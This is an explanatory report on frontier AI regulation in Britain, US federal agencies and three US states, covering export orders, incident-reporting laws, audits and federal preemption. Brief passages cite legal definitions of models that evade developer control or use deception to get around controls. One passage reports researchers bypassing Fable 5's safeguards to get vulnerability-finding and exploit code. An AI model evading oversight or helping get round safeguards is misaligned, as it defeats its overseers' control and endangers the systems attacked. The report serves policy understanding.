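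In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, said that the October plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She added that the duty to report incidents might fall only on the operators of essential services that were attacked. If so, a hospital would have to report a break-in by an AI agent, but the company whose agent did it would not. The hospital may not know that an AI agent was responsible or which company it belonged to.

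Peers and MPs have proposed legislation of their own. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, has proposed amendments to the cyber bill on statutory powers for AISI. Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, has introduced a private member's bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence. The bill defines this as a system that could seriously damage national security because it can displace or circumvent the human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Nobody can measure that capacity before a model exists, which is presumably why the bill would also have the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources used to build such a system. Sobel's bill does not have the government's support, and private member's bills seldom become law without it.

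Burnham moved some way towards the critics on 30 November, days after a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry. According to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026), he acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough and set out four guardrails, including prompt reporting of incidents by developers and independent checks on how they manage risks. Twelve days earlier, the business committee had asked for a British statute requiring both. Burnham wants to secure them by international agreement, through a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. In the meantime, he has asked the companies to be open and offered them AISI's help.

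## United States federal levers over frontier developers

Congress has passed no law on frontier models, so the United States, like Britain, has no regulator with a general power to approve or forbid one. But most frontier developers outside China are American companies, and federal officials can act against them under older laws on exports, trade practices and defence. In June 2026 the Commerce Department did so against Anthropic, which switched off its two newest models for every customer the same day.

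### From a duty to report to an offer of access

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required any company that trained or planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the Commerce Department about the training, who held the weights, how it protected them, and how the model had done in adversarial tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. The order gave officials information during training but no means of stopping a model. It relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Commerce had begun to use this power by January 2024. In September it proposed requiring quarterly reports, but it never issued the final rule.

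Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did not need a vote in Congress, because Biden had created the duty by order rather than statute. A later president could restore the duty the same way, as long as Congress keeps renewing the 1950 Act.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of AI laws, describes what followed as a deliberate turn to deregulation, including a December 2025 order against state AI laws. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, said the administration was considering an order requiring that such models be proven safe before release.

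The order that Trump signed on 2 June was much weaker than a draft from May. The draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before release, some in the industry wanted 14, and the signed version allows up to 30, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Under Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer may ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government access before other trusted partners get the model, and help to choose those partners. The same section states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

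### Which office can do what

Several parts of the government have some power over developers. Within the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, buys AI and includes the National Security Agency (NSA), whose director decides which models are "covered". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law on trade practices. White House offices coordinate these agencies. Congress writes the laws and the budget, and its committees can subpoena a developer's documents and executives.

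| Lever | Who uses it | Legal basis | Does it bind a developer? | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | CAISI, the NSA and other agencies | agreements with companies; Executive Order 14409 | no | shortly before release |
| Export order on a model | BIS | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | yes | internal use, release and afterwards |
| Chip export licence | BIS | the same Act | it binds chip sellers and data centres, and so limits Chinese developers | training |
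| Action against unfair or deceptive practices | FTC | section 5 of the FTC Act | yes | mostly after release |
| Contract terms and blacklisting | Defense Department and other buyers | procurement law | only if it sells to the government or its contractors | sale to the government |
| Emergency production powers | the president, through departments | Defense Production Act | yes, once the president invokes them | any |

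Federal officials thus have a lever they can use at every stage, but none was designed to keep an unsafe model off the market. Each of the many offices involved may also assume that another is dealing with the problem, a risk the *STPA Handbook* describes.

### Testing by agreement

CAISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is the American counterpart of Britain's AISI. It had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic under Biden, and in 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its testers look for national security risks, including whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). They can tell a developer what they found but cannot delay a model's launch.

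Executive Order 14409 added a second route, which focuses on models' cyber capabilities. Officials measure these with classified benchmarks, and the NSA director then decides whether the model is covered. Measured ability is a better guide to danger than training compute, and publishing the tests would let developers train for them. But a developer without close ties to the government cannot calculate in advance whether its model will be covered, whereas it can under the EU's compute threshold.

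The White House presented the detailed rules to companies on 4 August and decided not to publish them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing people at the meetings, that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. Officials from several agencies review the model for 30 days and prefer a version close to launch. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs, and the company's employees have limited access to it.

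The limit on employees is unusual because it affects internal use, which Chinese filing does not cover. But it lasts only for the review, so a company could use the model freely for months before submitting a near-final version. The framework also leaves out open-weight models, so an American company that publishes its weights avoids the review, even though nobody can recall the copies.

The companies at the meeting agreed to the framework, but some outsiders object to it for opposite reasons. Nolan (2026) quotes a nonprofit that wants stricter rules and says a rulebook only companies can read doesn't work. She also quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who favours light regulation and calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Smaller developers fear that customers will prefer models with the government's implicit approval. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) similarly warns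 that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the voluntary arrangements. That seems likely, because the same officials can award contracts and restrict exports.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Carlucci and colleagues found published documents in which nobody appeared responsible for some safety decisions, a problem these measures would help with. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), but it creates no legal duty. If a signatory advertised an audit that never took place, the FTC might treat the claim as deceptive, which would give the promise some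 indirect legal force.

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer and financial regulator with no background in the technology industry. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, also help lead it.

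The Super Intelligence Force is to review AI risks and how the government learns of breaches and other incidents, then recommend how to improve the federal response under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. The article draws partly on a Wall Street Journal report on the Force's charter. The Force reports to the president and his chief of staff, and has no power of its own to order a developer to do anything.

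The Force has 120 days to report. If that period began with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027. Neither the Force nor the Accord appears to have produced a public finding or audit by early December 2026. The Force's charter, as reported, does not include checking whether the six companies keep their promises.

### Consumer law, contracts and production orders

The FTC's main power comes from section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in almost any business. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The FTC could easily show deception if a developer advertised safety tests it never ran. If the developer admitted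 that it had run no tests, the FTC would have to argue unfairness instead, which would require showing that the lack of testing caused or was likely to cause such injury.

The FTC can compel companies to produce documents, and may do so in its current inquiry into AI labs. It can also seek an order that changes a product. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo app, delete facial recognition algorithms built with users' photos. But the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of section 5, and its investigations often take a year or more.

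Federal agencies can also set conditions when they buy AI. A July 2025 order requires them to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. This is the closest federal equivalent to China's review of political content, but it covers only government purchases, so the public can still use models that don't meet these conditions.

The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after contract talks broke down in early 2026. The dispute was about extra guardrails that Anthropic wanted on the military use of its models. Entrepreneur Loop's *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5* reports that defence contractors had to certify that they would not use Claude, and that Anthropic sued. The label did not end all federal business with the company. In September FedScoop reported that civilian agencies with strict security requirements could use Anthropic's new Fable 5.1 model.

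During the dispute the Pentagon reportedly also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to obtain the model on its own terms. The Act lets the president demand information from companies and make them put defence orders ahead of other customers' orders. Congress wrote it to increase production, so a president who wanted to stop a model would have to stretch it beyond that purpose. Both the blacklisting and the threat pressured Anthropic to loosen its safety limits.

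### Why Anthropic withdrew Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer networks. On 12 June, Anthropic received a government order that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from using either model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced that it would disable both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

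The order came from the Commerce Department, and a US official confirmed it, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. It was therefore formal and binding, although the government did not publish it. Its most likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Under that Act, Commerce can privately notify a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Commerce often sends such notices to chip suppliers about particular Chinese customers, but a ban on every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. American export rules also count releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which explains how the order could cover Anthropic's foreign employees.

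A report by Amazon researchers prompted it. They had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the report revealed nothing dangerous, because older models and a Chinese one, Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also causes more harmless coding requests to be refused.

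Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster reports of jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a common industry standard.

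The order worked much faster than the withdrawal in the earlier invented chatbot example, which took 56 days, but whether it reduced any danger is less clear. If Anthropic's comparison is right, attackers could get the same help elsewhere while defenders lost Mythos 5, so the order created a hazard of its own. Anthropic is an interested party, though, and it is also the source for the report that CAISI found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Officials who had just learned of a bypass in a powerful new model had some reason to stop access first and measure the danger afterwards.

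Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon. Its treatment of OpenAI two weeks later weakens that explanation without ruling it out. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a preview for government-approved partners at the administration's request. The request was informal, but OpenAI had just seen what a formal order could do to a competitor. British ministers can make the same kind of request, but they have much less power to back it up.

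The export power has gaps as a safety tool. A developer that could verify nationality might keep selling a dangerous model to Americans. Export rules also generally exempt published technology, so they would be hard to use against open weights. Nobody has tested in court whether the 2018 Act allows an order this broad, because Anthropic objected but complied. The company has said government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

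### Chips and rented computing

BIS has used its powers over chips for longer and more often than its powers over models. The chip powers hardly restrict American developers, which buy chips at home. For Chinese developers, American chip licensing may limit a training run more than any Chinese safety rule, because China's filing review does not cover training.

US export policy has changed direction several times. In May 2025 the administration said it would rescind Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export chips to most of the world and to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. In December it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. According to records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers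 by 11 May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries. Since October 2023 the rules had barred exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it was unclear whether this covered a data centre in Malaysia selling computing time to a Chinese customer. An interim final rule, in force since 19 November 2026, clarified that it was covered. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together. The rule can also apply to chips already installed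 abroad if the operator starts renting them to such customers.

The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training. If 750 of them sustained 40 percent of that, they would take

10^25 ÷ (750 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 3.3 × 10^7 seconds,

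or almost 13 months, to reach the EU's threshold. The largest Chinese training runs, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, would take more than two years. The rule therefore obstructs large training runs but leaves room for experiments and for running finished models, especially if a company rents smaller amounts from unconnected data centres.

The rule has other provisions:

- Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.
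- Exporters need a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting conditions.
- Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, do not count towards the restriction on rented computing.
- The AI Diffusion Rule is now formally gone.

Enforcement depends on sellers and data centres knowing who their customers are and who owns those customers. BIS expects them to keep records and to treat a data centre's refusal to answer questions as a warning sign. A Chinese company could still hide behind an intermediary, and applying the recommender exemption requires someone to know what the rented chips are used for.

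The bureau's legal authority is also open to challenge. It had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the customer receives no hardware or software. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had also backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The bureau now says that the 2023 rule banned such rentals all along, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) openly doubts.

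In its announcement of the new rule, BIS (2026) attributed the text partly to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of disagreement within the government. Executive Order 14409 also increased the Treasury's influence by putting it in charge of setting up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

Members of both parties, including the Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leader, want to add chip provisions to the annual defence bill, which Congress was still negotiating at the start of December 2026. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would indefinitely ban Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips or renting time on them. Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January, have promised to investigate the administration's chip decisions. A statute would settle whether BIS may regulate rented computing, a question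 the courts may otherwise have to decide.

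## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three states have passed laws on frontier developers, while Congress has not. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York finalized the text of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Each law requires the largest developers to publish their safety rules, follow them and report serious incidents. None lets state officials judge a model before its release. President Trump opposes state AI laws. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) reports that his December 2025 order has already cut back legislation in Colorado and Utah.

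### Which developers and which dangers

The three laws share so much wording that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats them as one regulatory template. All three define a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A *large* frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Most duties, and all the penalties for breaking safety rules, apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents, but these laws set no fine if they don't.

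The compute figure includes any later training the developer does on the model. A company that used 8 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 3 × 10^25 for later fine-tuning would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and fall under the laws. The largest Chinese training runs are far below the threshold, so for now the laws probably apply only to American developers.

The danger they address is "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of the following:

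- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The list is similar to the one Britain's AISI uses, and it does not cover political speech, discrimination or privacy. The legal definition of a catastrophe also excludes smaller disasters, such as a chatbot helping a poisoner kill ten people, and cases where a chatbot repeats a recipe that anyone could find in a library.

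### What developers publish and report

The main document is the frontier AI framework, in which a large developer describes how it handles ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside evaluators, the protection of unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must review the framework at least once a year.

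Developers must publish the second document, a transparency report, by the time they release a new or substantially modified model. Large developers must summarise their risk assessments in it, including the results and how much outsiders took part. They may put this information in the system card, the technical description that many developers already publish with a model.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
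|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | over 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | same | same |
| Published | framework; report with each release | same | same, plus a redacted audit report every year |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency, and the attorney general |
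| Whistleblower protection | for safety staff | none in the Act | for safety staff |
| Highest penalty for breaking safety rules | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Who can sue for it | attorney general | attorney general | attorney general |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 |

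Illinois's law sets no separate start date for incident reporting or whistleblower protection, so these should take effect when the law does, which under the state's usual rule is 1 January 2027.

Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. Few other rules anywhere give officials regular information about models that a company is using but has not released. Developers can change the schedule on their own in California, but need the state office's agreement in New York and Illinois.

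According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law's text, a developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident", and New York and Illinois copied the list:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

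Except in cases of deception, no one has to report an event unless it has caused harm. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to tell the state under these laws, although the EU's Code of Practice gives it five days to report such a theft. Nor would anyone have to report the researcher's discovery in the earlier chatbot example. The researcher could report it through the public channel that each state must provide, but officials would not have to review the message.

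The states keep most of what they learn confidential. Incident reports are exempt from public records laws. The offices publish only yearly summaries without company names, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

California and Illinois protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Developers may not punish these employees for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general or a federal authority, and may not forbid such reports by contract. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who reports a concern monthly updates on what they have done about it. Other engineers in the two states, and everyone at a frontier developer in New York, must rely on general whistleblower law.

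### The New York office

New York's law was originally stricter. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes an original text with penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. That text would also have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature would rewrite it. She objected in a memorandum, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes, that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The replacement follows California's law so closely that Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' frameworks and transparency reports identical.

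New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists this as one of the marked differences from California's law. The 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so the company cannot wait until it finishes investigating.

New York also created an office to supervise developers within the department that regulates banks and insurers. Developers each pay a proportional share of its costs. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the office write regulations and consider further reporting requirements, such as having developers provide information after an incident or submit their frameworks directly. New York can therefore ask for more information as models change without a new law. California's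 Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to lawmakers.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center sees the three laws as a coordinated set, in which California's provides transparency, New York's adds incident reporting and an oversight office, and Illinois's adds audits. The laws overlap more than this division suggests, because New York and Illinois repeat California's publication duties and Illinois also has the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. In practice, a developer that operates in all three states will need one framework and will have to meet the shortest reporting deadline and undergo a yearly audit.

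### Audits in Illinois

From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance. No other state requires this, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a move from documents developers write about themselves to verification by outsiders.

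The auditor needs demonstrated competence and access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff with real authority are responsible for them. An auditor could therefore fill some of the gaps that Carlucci and colleagues found in developers' public documents.

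The audit under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers compliance with the section on frameworks and transparency. That section lets each developer set its own thresholds, so an auditor can check whether a company kept to its limit on help with biological weapons but has no official standard for judging whether the limit was sensible. The law also doesn't require the auditor to test the model. Financial auditors are in a better position because the companies they audit don't write the accounting rules.

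The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and may forbid it to copy documents or take notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general is also entitled only to a redacted version, though the law's confidentiality clause allows for the possibility that state officials may sometimes receive unredacted reports. These restrictions protect trade secrets and security, but they also let the developer initially decide what officials see.

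Illinois will accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own law, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits.

### California's rules for auditors

SB 53 does not require developers to be audited, only to disclose how far they used outside evaluators. In July 2025 legislators added a duty to hire an outside evaluator, but they removed it before the final vote. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that deal with the auditors.

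SB 813 creates a status called "independent verification organization". By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for it, including technical skill, independence from the company under assessment and fees that do not depend on the result. The agency must also set procedures for suspending an organisation that misrepresents its work or has a conflict of interest. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version would have set up a state commission to write standards for assessing models. The final law omits the commission.

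The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme voluntary. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) confirms that no company has to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit as a condition of developing or releasing a model. A company might still want an audit because, if somebody sues over harm from its model, an audit under a recognised standard counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

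AB 1405 is stricter, but it applies to auditors rather than developers. The Government Operations Agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the internal controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

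Earlier versions would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, but legislators weakened this safeguard. The final version bars auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors who hope to work for a company later therefore have some reason to go easy on it, and the field is small enough for this to matter.

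These laws could help Illinois as well as California, because a developer that needs an Illinois audit could choose a firm with Californian credentials. But Illinois's audit duty begins on California's deadline for having its criteria ready, a year before the register has to open, so the first Illinois auditors will probably start work without either credential.

### What no state can order

None of the three laws gives an official the power to refuse a release, pause training, or order a company to change or withdraw a model. California came closest with SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS found no such provision in the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan.

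In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, but not what the model can do. Like the Chinese rule that a chatbot needs a filing number, this makes filing a condition of operating, but neither state law provides for an office to reject a statement because the model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid share.

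New York's power to make regulations is a weaker basis for making developers wait for approval, because the Act mentions only reporting and publication when it describes the extra requirements the office may consider. A regulation requiring approval would go well beyond those, and a developer would challenge it.

All three laws preserve remedies that exist elsewhere, so an attorney general could use general state law to ask a court to stop an unlawful business practice. The attorney general would have to persuade a judge that missing paperwork or a broken promise justified taking a model offline, and the new laws do not help make that case. Under the new laws themselves, the states enforce the rules by suing for money after the event. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. However, the laws do not define what counts as a single violation,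 so an attorney general might count several in one release.

### Companies that write their own rules

Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, has said that AI companies "grade their own homework". The website AnIntent uses the remark to describe the situation that Illinois's audits are meant to change. Wisor's group was one of the three sponsors of California's SB 53, according to a California Legislature analysis, so his remark suggests that the law's own supporters saw publication as a first step.

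The companies also influenced the template. CSIS concludes that modest bills mirroring industry practice became law, while heavier ones failed. It adds that Anthropic published its own proposal for a transparency law while legislators were debating theirs, with the stated aim of informing them. Developers therefore helped design the law that requires each of them to write the rules it must follow.

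In the findings at the start of SB 53, the California legislature reasoned that reporting had to be mandatory because, although major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. New York's legislature repeated this reasoning. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it made the related argument that competition could otherwise tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. SB 53's penalties apply to a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", which makes the commitments in a published framework legally binding.

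How much this achieves depends on what the company promises. For example, a company might promise in its framework not to release a model that gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon until an outside laboratory has tested its safeguards. If the company releases such a model without the test, the attorney general can sue for the breach, and can sue again if the company claims in its transparency report that the test took place. California is then enforcing a limit on release that none of its officials could have imposed. If the company promises only to consider outside testing where appropriate, it is almost impossible for it to break that promise.

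The laws thus give companies a reason to draft vaguely, since promising more increases their legal risk. New York requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California requires one that describes how it "approaches" them, and a court might find the difference significant. Publicity also discourages vagueness, because customers, journalists and rival companies can compare the documents.

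A developer can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. Read literally, this would allow a company to loosen a limit, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. The transparency report published with the model must describe the steps the company took under its framework, so a careful reader might notice the change sooner. From 2028, an Illinois auditor could also ask when the limit changed and why.

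## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

The federal government and the states are competing to control the same companies. Since 2025 the Trump administration and some members of Congress have tried to cancel or limit the duties that states have imposed on frontier developers. For most of the first year, the federal side concentrated on removing state rules and proposed little to replace them.

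### How federal law displaces state law

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, which is called preemption. Congress can write preemption into a statute through an express preemption clause, which can be very broad. Legal 500's *The FRESH Act Could Upend The Patchwork Of State PFAS Laws* (2026) describes a draft food bill that would override any state requirement "not identical to" the federal one, including stricter state limits on harmful chemicals in packaging.

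Without an express preemption clause, a court can find conflict preemption if a company cannot obey both the federal and state laws, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. Floor preemption is a milder kind of express preemption, in which Congress sets a minimum standard and overrides only weaker state laws.

If Congress required developers to report incidents within, say, five days, that deadline would be longer than the 72 hours New York and Illinois allow but shorter than California's 15 days.

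| What Congress chooses | 72-hour state deadline | 15-day state deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Express preemption of all state reporting rules | displaced | displaced |
| No clause, so only conflict preemption | survives | survives |
| Floor preemption | survives | displaced |

In the second row, both state deadlines survive because a company that reports within 72 hours complies with every deadline. A court might decide otherwise if Congress had chosen five days to give developers time to investigate before reporting.

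An executive order cannot override a state's law by itself, because it is an instruction from the president to federal officials. Those officials can still sue a state or withhold money from it. Only the Constitution, treaties, laws passed by Congress, and agency regulations issued under a power that Congress granted can override a state's law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, has made this legal point against each federal move, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He is an advocate, but this argument is ordinary constitutional law.

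### The moratorium and the executive order

In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their budget bill. It would have been valid express preemption, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports.

On 11 December 2025, Trump then signed Executive Order 14365, which required the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to contest state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that states whose rules the administration considered "onerous" would also lose access to part of the money in BEAD, a federal programme that pays for broadband networks. The order treats regulation itself as the hazard, so it gives federal officials no new means of controlling developers.

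A lawsuit does not block a state law until a judge rules against it, and a state can keep its law by giving up the broadband money. A president's authority to add such a condition to money that Congress has already appropriated is also open to dispute.

The White House followed on 20 March 2026 with a legislative framework in which it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC said the framework offered little protection. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, welcomed its urgency but warned that overly restrictive rules might bring legal challenges. The framework had no legal force, and the moratorium's failure suggested that Congress would not pass a plain ban on state laws.

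### Utah and Colorado

The administration's clearest success came in Utah, which its own party governs. Republican state representative Doug Fiefia's HB 286 would have covered developers that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Those with at least $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. If they also ran a chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could access, they would have had to publish a child protection plan. The bill would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue.

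The bill passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the Utah Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill then died in the Senate. The letter was not binding, but a Republican leader had good reason to take it seriously. Its effect may not last, because Fiefia unseated a sitting state senator in a June primary with 69.5 percent of the vote and plans to bring the bill back.

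Colorado's case is harder to interpret. Its 2024 AI Act dealt mainly with discrimination by AI systems that help decide things like who gets a job or a loan, not with frontier AI. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. Before any court ruled, legislators replaced it with a milder law based on giving people notice, which Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed on 14 May 2026. EPIC complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements.

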